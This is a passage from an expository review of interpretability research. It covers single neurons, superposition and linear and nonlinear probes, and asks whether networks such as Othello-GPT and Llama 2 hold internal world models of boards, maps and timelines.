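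Some researchers have proposed a comparable specialisation for everyday physics. In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues scanned people who watched unstable towers of blocks. Regions in the frontal and parietal lobes were more active when people judged which way a tower would fall than when they judged the colours of its blocks. In 2019, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues decoded the mass of objects from activity in these regions, and the decoding carried over between different kinds of scene. This is closer to evidence for a world model, since mass is a hidden property needed for physical prediction. The case for a dedicated physics module is weaker because, as Fischer and colleagues observed, the regions overlap with areas active in many demanding tasks, especially planning actions and using tools. Brain scans also cannot distinguish a region full of specialised cells from one in which every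 neuron contributes to many variables, because they measure blood flow and each point in a scan pools the activity of a very large number of neurons.

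## Recordings from single neurons in artificial networks

Electrodes can record from only a tiny share of a brain's neurons, but in an artificial network researchers can read every neuron exactly, on as many inputs as they like, and can change any activation while the network runs. If a world model cell exists, a thorough search should find it. Some early searches found single neurons that seemed to represent something complicated, the best known being in a network trained on product reviews.

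### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The network was recurrent, meaning that it kept a running state, here a list of 4,096 numbers, which it updated after reading each character. Its only task was to predict the next character, and the data had no labels for whether a review was favourable.

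To see what the network's final state contained, Radford and colleagues trained linear classifiers to label reviews as positive or negative from that state. On IMDB film reviews, the activations of one neuron formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cutoff on this neuron alone labeled 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. They concluded that this neuron held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

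They then held the neuron at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. One review written at +1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one written at −1 included "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained favourable sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper gives sample reviews but no count of how often the method worked. Still, the effect was reliable enough for others to use. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes the same technique as a way to control the tone of fake reviews.

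Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned whether the sentiment neuron was as important as it looked. They trained classifiers on the original network's full state, on the state without that neuron, and on the neuron alone. The table shows the percentage of reviews each classifier labelled correctly.

| Reviews | All neurons | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
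|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film, short) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film, short) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon (products) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (film, full length) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets were more accurate than the sentiment neuron on the Stanford reviews.

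The other neurons therefore carry much information about sentiment. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's input and left it running in the network, so these results do not show that the network could do without it. In a recurrent network, each neuron can influence the others at the next character, so some of the information in the other neurons may have come from the sentiment neuron. The experiment that fixed the sentiment neuron's value remains good evidence that it affects what the network writes.

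The state also tracks something narrower than a review's overall sentiment, because its final value depends heavily on the last few words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford review, accuracy using all neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than guessing. Radford and colleagues likewise describe the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

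### Multimodal neurons and a missing city

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons that resemble the concept cells in human brains. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that learned to match images with text. According to OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the text "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire.

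The same OpenAI researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. Yet CLIP could often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. They concluded that the information was probably somewhere in the activations, either as a direction or as a more complex shape.

Later work on language models treats clear single-neuron representations as exceptions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to a single feature (a property of the input that the network represents). Barez and colleagues recount that follow-up studies found neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and those that respond to only one feature monosemantic.

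### Sixty-four variables that no single neuron reveals

A network can store a variable perfectly even when each neuron contains only a trace of it. The earlier example of two neurons with activations c + f and c − f extends to any number of neurons that is a power of two. Suppose a network stores 64 independent variables, x₁ to x₆₄, in 64 neurons, and each variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variables could be the colours of the pieces on a full board.

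The network could give each variable its own neuron. It could also mix them using a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. To build one, start with a single 1, arrange four copies of the grid in a square, reverse the signs in the bottom-right copy, and repeat. After six rounds, the grid H has 64 rows and 64 columns. Let neuron i have the activation

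aᵢ = (Hᵢ,₁x₁ + Hᵢ,₂x₂ + … + Hᵢ,₆₄x₆₄) / 8.

Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, makes this a pure rotation, which leaves all lengths and angles as they were. Each neuron has a variance of 1, and each variable contributes 1/64 of it. The correlation between any neuron and any variable is therefore 1/8 or −1/8, and a neuron explains (1/8)² = 1/64, or about 1.6%, of a variable's variance. Someone who guessed a variable from the sign of one neuron would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the right weighted sum recovers every variable exactly:

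xⱼ = (H₁,ⱼa₁ + H₂,ⱼa₂ + … + H₆₄,ⱼa₆₄) / 8.

This works because any two columns of H also agree in exactly half their places. When we substitute the formula for the activations, xⱼ appears 64 times with weight 1/64, and the contributions of the other variables cancel.

Removing a neuron is no more informative than recording from it. If we set a₁ to zero and use the same weighted sum, the result for each variable changes by |a₁|/8, typically about 0.125, and the sign is still correct for every variable in all but two of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time, by either method, could easily conclude that the network has no representation of the board, even though it has a perfect one.

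### Superposition

The rotated network has as many neurons as variables. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d.

If two random directions are each represented by a vector of length 1, their overlap is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The products are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. The residual stream of the largest GPT-2 model has 1,600 dimensions, so the typical overlap there is about 1/40, or 0.025.

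Suppose a network gives each feature a random direction and represents an input by adding up the directions of the features present. To check for one feature, we measure the overlap between this sum and the feature's direction. The feature itself contributes 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every other active feature adds a positive or negative error of about 0.025. Independent errors partly cancel, so 20 other active features add noise of about √20 × 0.025, or 0.11. If we count a feature as present when the result is above 0.5, we will be wrong about four times in a million.

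With 400 active features, the noise rises to 0.5 and the same rule fails about one time in six. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Many properties of text are sparse, since few passages contain Python code or mention San Francisco.

Choosing the directions carefully could not reduce their overlap much below that of random directions. A formula in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) implies that among any 100,000 directions in 1,600 dimensions, at least one pair overlaps by 0.0248 or more.

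Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The ReLU helps because it can remove small amounts of interference. They caution that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

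Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from real language models. In its final step, a language model compares the residual stream with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary often has more than 50,000 tokens, but the vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions, so they have to overlap. Across four families of models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, as the theory predicts. But these vectors represent tokens, so the result does not directly show how the middle layers store concepts.

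When a network has more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons will be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that they also occur when features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons, as in the Hadamard example. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they can also result from noise or from training penalties that encourage sparse activity.

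### Which axes matter

Individual neurons have a special status in an MLP's hidden layer because rotating the activations there changes what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45°, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Training can therefore favour aligning features with individual neurons, but it isn't guaranteed to.

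The residual stream, by contrast, should work equally well under any rotation. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this in a 200-million-parameter model, after simplifying one step that treated the axes slightly differently from other directions. When they rotated the stream at random and adjusted the weights to match, performance barely changed. Models trained with such rotations built in learned as well as ordinary ones.

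In the ordinary model, however, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer, which would be very unlikely if the axes had no special status. The suspected cause was the training algorithm Adam. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, by Caples and Neuhaus, tested this by training the same small model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. The coordinates' excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and large if a few values are extreme, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent.

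This explains why the stream's axes are special in practice, at least in small models. But it gives little reason to expect world model cells there, because a coordinate can have extreme values without representing anything in the world.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron can respond to one kind of thing without being important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined this in networks that classify images. They measured how selective each unit was with the index

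selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class of image and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1. The researchers then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In two of the three networks, a "unit" was a whole set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image.

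Selective units were no more important than others, judging by the damage caused by removing them. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. Selective units were also no more important than others in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs.

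These results have several limits. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A neuron that detects wheels might represent wheels perfectly but get a low score because cars, trucks and bicycles all activate it. Overall accuracy can also hide specific damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left the total unchanged. And if several neurons carry the same information, removing one may have no visible effect.

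Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problems of removing units from a finished network by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity in every layer except the last. Penalising selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by over 2%. In another network, the penalty reduced average selectivity about twentyfold, nearly to zero, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Weighted combinations of neurons also became less selective under the penalty, so it had not simply moved the selectivity from individual neurons into combinations of them.

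Image classifiers can therefore work well without class-selective neurons in their middle layers. Such neurons may still help a network learn, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters during the first passes through the training data.

### Concepts in single neurons of language models

Some neurons in language models closely match one concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for more than 100 features in seven models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used linear classifiers that predict a feature from at most k neurons, so setting k = 1 finds the neuron that best predicts it.

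In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent broad facts about the context, such as whether the text is Python code. In the early layers, the models represented many features, such as the compound "social security", through combinations of polysemantic neurons. Some features had dedicated neurons only in the larger models, while others split into finer features or showed no clear trend as model size increased.

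*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes further kinds of neuron that recur across GPT-2 models. Some respond to a particular letter of the alphabet, others to the previous token, and others to non-English text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each strongly promote words related to one more specific concept. Removing them makes the model worse at producing facts about that concept. Designing a model to have sparse activity can make such neurons more common. In the sparse models in *TopK Language Models* (2025), amplifying one neuron can steer the text towards its concept.

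*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for studying neurons. The researchers looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 MLP neurons were enough, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the other MLP neurons with averages, the model kept nearly all its preference for the correct verb. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, in which a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. By that measure, the set needed was about 100 times larger.

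Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Rescaling one neuron, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This neuron affects whether the model answers with a capital or a state, but it doesn't represent which state is involved.

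For the Dallas question, the researchers found two neurons related to Texas. Suppressing both made the model name the capitals of other states. Other neurons fit their roles less well. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers assembled these groups by hand, choosing 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 that substantially affected the answer.

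Most of the single neurons found so far in language models represent the kind of text being read or the kind of word to produce next. They rarely represent variables of the situation the text describes, although networks trained on puzzles and board games have some neurons that come closer to doing so.

### What a single-neuron search can detect

A single-neuron search can find a variable that lies along, or close to, one neuron's axis, but the neuron may represent something slightly different from its label. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a "politician" neuron. If the test data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, a neuron for anything political will look like a match. If the data contain politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general will. It helps to check how often the neuron fires without the feature and how often it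 fails to fire when the feature is present. Frequent false alarms suggest that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader, while frequent misses suggest that it represents something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French. Gurnee and colleagues found no way to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, since nobody can test it on every possible input.

When a search for a single neuron that tracks a variable fails, the variable may be absent, but it may also be encoded along a direction that spans many neurons or stored in superposition. Recording from neurons one at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Removing neurons one at a time cannot distinguish them either, and can also miss a variable that several neurons duplicate.

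Allowing the classifier more neurons helps distinguish the possibilities. If one neuron predicts a variable as well as the whole layer does, the variable has something like its own cell. In the Hadamard example, the best weighted sum of k neurons explains k/64 of a variable's variance, so ten neurons explain about 16% and 32 explain half. Recovering the variable exactly takes all 64, and a classifier that uses all 64 is an ordinary linear probe.

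## Probes: reading the state of the world from many neurons at once

Researchers have used probes that read all the neurons in a layer to recover board positions, poker hands and the coordinates of cities from networks trained only to predict the next move or word. These results need careful interpretation, because a probe may do most of the computation itself or miss a world model that the network does have.

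### How a linear probe works

Training a probe requires activations paired with facts about the world. For an Othello network, researchers run many game transcripts through it and save the residual stream vector h at a chosen layer after each move. An ordinary Othello program works out what was on each square after that move. The researchers then train the probe, a small classifier, to predict the contents of a square from h, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

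In the notation of *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a linear probe computes Wh + b. The square F5, for example, can be black, white or empty. If h has 512 numbers, W has three rows of 512 weights and b has three constants, so each possible answer gets a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 4 for black, 1 for white and −2 for empty become 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%.

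The penalty for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If F5 was black, the penalty here is 0.05, and if it was white, 3.05. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average penalty. Apart from the constants in b, whether the probe gives black a higher probability than white depends only on the difference between two rows of W, which is a direction in the residual stream. The full board needs 64 such probes, with 98,304 weights in total.

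Researchers measure a probe's accuracy on games it did not see in training and compare it with the accuracy of guessing. In an average Othello position, 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right 53% of the time. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, which shows where in the network the information becomes available. If they report only the best layer, they need to choose it on separate validation data, because choosing it on the test data inflates the result.

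### Black or white

The best-known probing experiment used the original Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one copy on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people, mostly at championships, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the input didn't show how the squares are arranged. The copy trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

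The network could not have achieved this by memorising transcripts. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games that never began with one of them, C5. Its error rate was still 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen.

They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes pass h through a hidden row of ReLU neurons before computing the scores. The table gives the highest accuracy in any layer.

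| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained on random games | 79.6% | 98.3% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a nonlinear form. Alternatively, the nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself, in the extreme case by replaying the game from a stored list of moves. The result for the untrained network is evidence against this extreme case, because the same kind of probe scored only 74.6% there. But the comparison does not rule out a milder version, in which the trained network does most of the computation and the probe does the last step.

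### Mine or yours

The milder version was close to the truth. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that some neurons fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. This pattern makes sense if the network represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colour of every piece turns black's legal moves into white's, so one set of rules works for both players if pieces are represented as "mine" and "yours".

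A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let s be +1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece's colour, with +1 for black, is then c = s × t:

| About to move | Piece belongs to | s | t | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
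| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

If the four cases are equally common, c has no correlation with s, with t, or with any weighted sum of them. A linear probe trained in the usual way therefore gives both zero weight and predicts c no better than chance. It can still recognise empty squares, so it should be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the rest, for a total of 76.5%. This is close to the 79.6% that Li and colleagues found.

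A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty, because

s × t = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − 1,

which takes just two hidden neurons. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned something equivalent, though nobody had taken them apart to check.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea on the same network by training linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". On 1,000 games not used to train them, the probes' accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% at the seventh. Linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%. As a baseline, choosing the most common contents of each square at each stage of the game gave 61.8%. A second baseline, a probe on an untrained network, scored 34–37%, which is not very informative because always answering "empty"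 would score higher.

Linear probes also recovered which pieces flip on each move. Both teams edited the network's internal representation of the board and found that the network's predictions changed to match, which is stronger evidence than probing can provide.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from a simpler linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Olah's prediction was right in this case.

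The linear colour probes scored low because they looked for a variable that seemed natural to people, while the network used a different one. The low scores therefore did not show that the network lacked a linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who looked for distance would call the representation nonlinear, but Newton's law uses the square, so the square may be the more natural variable for the network. The mouse recordings raised the reverse problem, because the decoder succeeded with an ideal observer's estimate even though the mice were probably tracking something simpler.

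### Comparing seven language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of roughly 24 million random games, each model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

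Yuan and Søgaard were concerned that probes pick up spurious correlations, so they compared models with each other instead of training probes for the board. They took two models' activations for the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. After this alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 69.2% and 97.2%, depending on the models and the training data, where 100% means that the vectors point in the same direction. (Their abstract gives up to 99%.) They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probing results.

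That conclusion goes too far, because two networks could have similar activations if both store the last few moves rather than a board. The aligned models had each trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still ranked an illegal move first between 27% and 38% of the time, so those models did not share an accurate and well-used board. The study shows that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but the evidence that a network represents the board still comes mainly from probes and interventions on the original Othello-GPT.

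### Chess and poker

In 2024, Adam Karvonen found that a language model trained on chess games also represents the board and estimates the players' skill, as recounted in *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025). Skill never appears on the board, but estimating it can help a network predict what people will play next.

Kamel and colleagues studied poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, so a world model would have to represent how likely different hidden states are as well as what is on the table. The team trained a network of GPT-2's size on more than two million simulated hands and probed it for two variables. One was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs, which follows from the visible cards. The other was equity, the player's chance of winning, which they estimated by simulation.

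Linear probes identified the hand rank with about 80% accuracy and nonlinear probes with about 98%. For equity, the researchers masked all private cards except one player's. The nonlinear probe's predictions correlated with the simulated equity values at 0.59, accounting for about a third of the variation.

The gap between 80% and 98% resembles the one in Othello and has the same two possible explanations. The network might represent hand rank in a form that a linear probe for the usual categories misses, or the nonlinear probe might compute the rank from the cards. The second explanation is plausible because both variables were easiest to decode in the earliest layers, where the network has done the least processing. A comparison with an untrained network would help decide between the two, but Kamel and colleagues report none in their main text. They also had too few examples of rarer hands,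 such as straights and flushes, to probe for them. The equity result is more interesting because it concerns uncertainty, but a correlation of 0.59 is modest, and a player's own cards alone indicate a good deal about the chance of winning.

### Maps and timelines in language models

Games have exact rules and a small state, but researchers have also probed general language models for facts about the real world. In the best-known work of this kind, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models represent space linearly.

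They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, along with places in the United States and New York City. Three further datasets contained historical figures with their years of death, works of art and entertainment with their release dates, and news headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name or headline through the model and saved the residual stream at its last token.

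Because latitude and dates are continuous, the probes used regression instead of softmax. If A is the table of activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates, training chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the total squared error, and the second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means they are worse than that.

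In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest in the family, linear probes reached an R² of 0.911 for places worldwide, 0.864 for places in the United States and 0.835 for historical figures. Nonlinear probes improved these figures by at most 0.015. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Gurnee and Tegmark also identified individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" whose activity varies with location or date, so a search of single neurons can reveal some of this information.

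They describe such maps as basic ingredients of a world model and do not claim that the model can simulate anything. They also point out that the probe could produce a map that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model has a separate feature for being in each country but doesn't represent where the countries are. The probe could learn to output about 47° of latitude for anything in France and about 0° for anything in Kenya. Its predictions would form a recognisable map, but the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates in its own training data.

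To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 when the country was in the probe's training data and 0.164 when it was not. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could also have features for larger regions that include several countries.

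### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn to answer correctly from almost any representation that preserves its input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this capacity. It studied probes that read the representations of ELMo, an earlier language model, and assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary received a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo could correspond to these labels, so a probe could do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

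Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is high, memorisation alone does not explain the probe's accuracy on the real task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

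The three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large nonlinear probe can memorise nearly any assignment of labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes memorise labels.

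*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label, and a probe's ability to do that may not be a good guide to its ability to learn grammar. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probing result, but it does not prove that the probe's accuracy came entirely from its own training rather than from information in the network.

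More recent control tasks test for a specific shortcut that researchers suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning still lead to success when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than the shuffled control, so they detected more than position. The Othello baseline that picks the most common contents of a square at each stage of the game has a similar purpose.

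Comparing the trained network with an untrained one addresses a different worry, that the answer is already easy to extract from the input. Nonlinear probes were about 75% accurate on an untrained Othello-GPT and 98% accurate on the trained one, so the trained network must have contributed a great deal. But those probes apparently still had to combine two variables to get the colour, so passing this test shows only that the network did some of the computation. The linear "mine or yours" probes are better evidence because they leave so little for the probe to compute.

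### Is the map already in the words?

Even if the probe did not create the map, the map could come from counts of which words appear near each other, since places in the same country are mentioned alongside the same languages, currencies and politicians.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the mathematics of this for word embeddings. A word embedding assigns each word one fixed vector, based only on which words appear near which in a large body of text. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

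M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M_ij is positive if the words appear together more often than they would by chance. Embeddings capture the strongest patterns in the table of all these values.

Suppose that for the months of the year, M_ij depends only on how far apart two months are. Karkada and colleagues prove that the patterns are then waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, a month's vector is, up to scaling and a choice of axes,

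(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …),

with the slower waves having the larger amplitudes. The first two numbers put the months on a circle. Historical years and places on a map do not wrap around, but they produce similar slow waves.

A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude by adding these waves together, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a sloping line. The squared error shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components the probe uses and D is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

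Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle of months survived even when they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the data. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and these were enough to restore the order. The theory covers fixed word vectors, but language models also use context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the context settles which is meant, the circle of months becomes clearer from layer to layer.

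In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result such word associations can reproduce. He used the same places, historical figures and type of probe, but replaced the model's activations with fixed vectors. Some were averages of the vectors for the words in a name. Others came from Wikipedia2Vec, which has one vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes places and people with the same name. The table compares them on the items that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

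| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

A probe can also get a high R² without any information about where places are within a country. Barenholtz calculated that placing every location at the average coordinates of its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models reached. When he left whole continents out of the probe's training data, the probe did worse than guessing the average location for every representation he tested.

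But the language models do represent some geography within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from country membership, a new probe could still partly order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the fixed word vectors added beyond country lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Country labels and fixed word vectors therefore do not explain everything the model represents about location, though richer word associations might explain more. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, and notes that models larger than those he tested might do better.

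A map learned from word statistics can still be a map. Texts mention nearby places together because the places are near each other, and a network could use a map learned this way. The objection affects the narrower claim that the model's layers computed the map by going beyond simple associations. Gurnee and Tegmark's probing results do not establish that claim.

The objection is much weaker against Othello-GPT. The colours of the pieces depend on the order of the moves, but an average of fixed vectors for the moves would be the same in any order. The board therefore has to come from processing the sequence.

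### Information that the network does not use

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information a probe finds. The mouse recordings had the same limitation, and Gurnee and Tegmark explicitly acknowledge it in their own probes.

This caution applies to Othello too. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of games, the network often had all the legal moves right before the layer where the complete board became readable. It may have simpler ways of finding legal moves when few empty squares remain. The network can represent the board accurately without using it for every prediction, and changing the activations is the direct way to find out which predictions depend on it.

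### How much a failed probe shows

A probe's failure is evidence only against the kind of representation it could have found. The linear colour probes on Othello-GPT ruled out a linear code for black and white, but the network did have a linear code for "mine" and "yours". In a later example, a network trained on Sudoku did not appear to represent the board cell by cell. Before concluding that a network lacks a world model, researchers should therefore try several descriptions of the same state, including ones that fit the network's task better than they fit a human's view of it.

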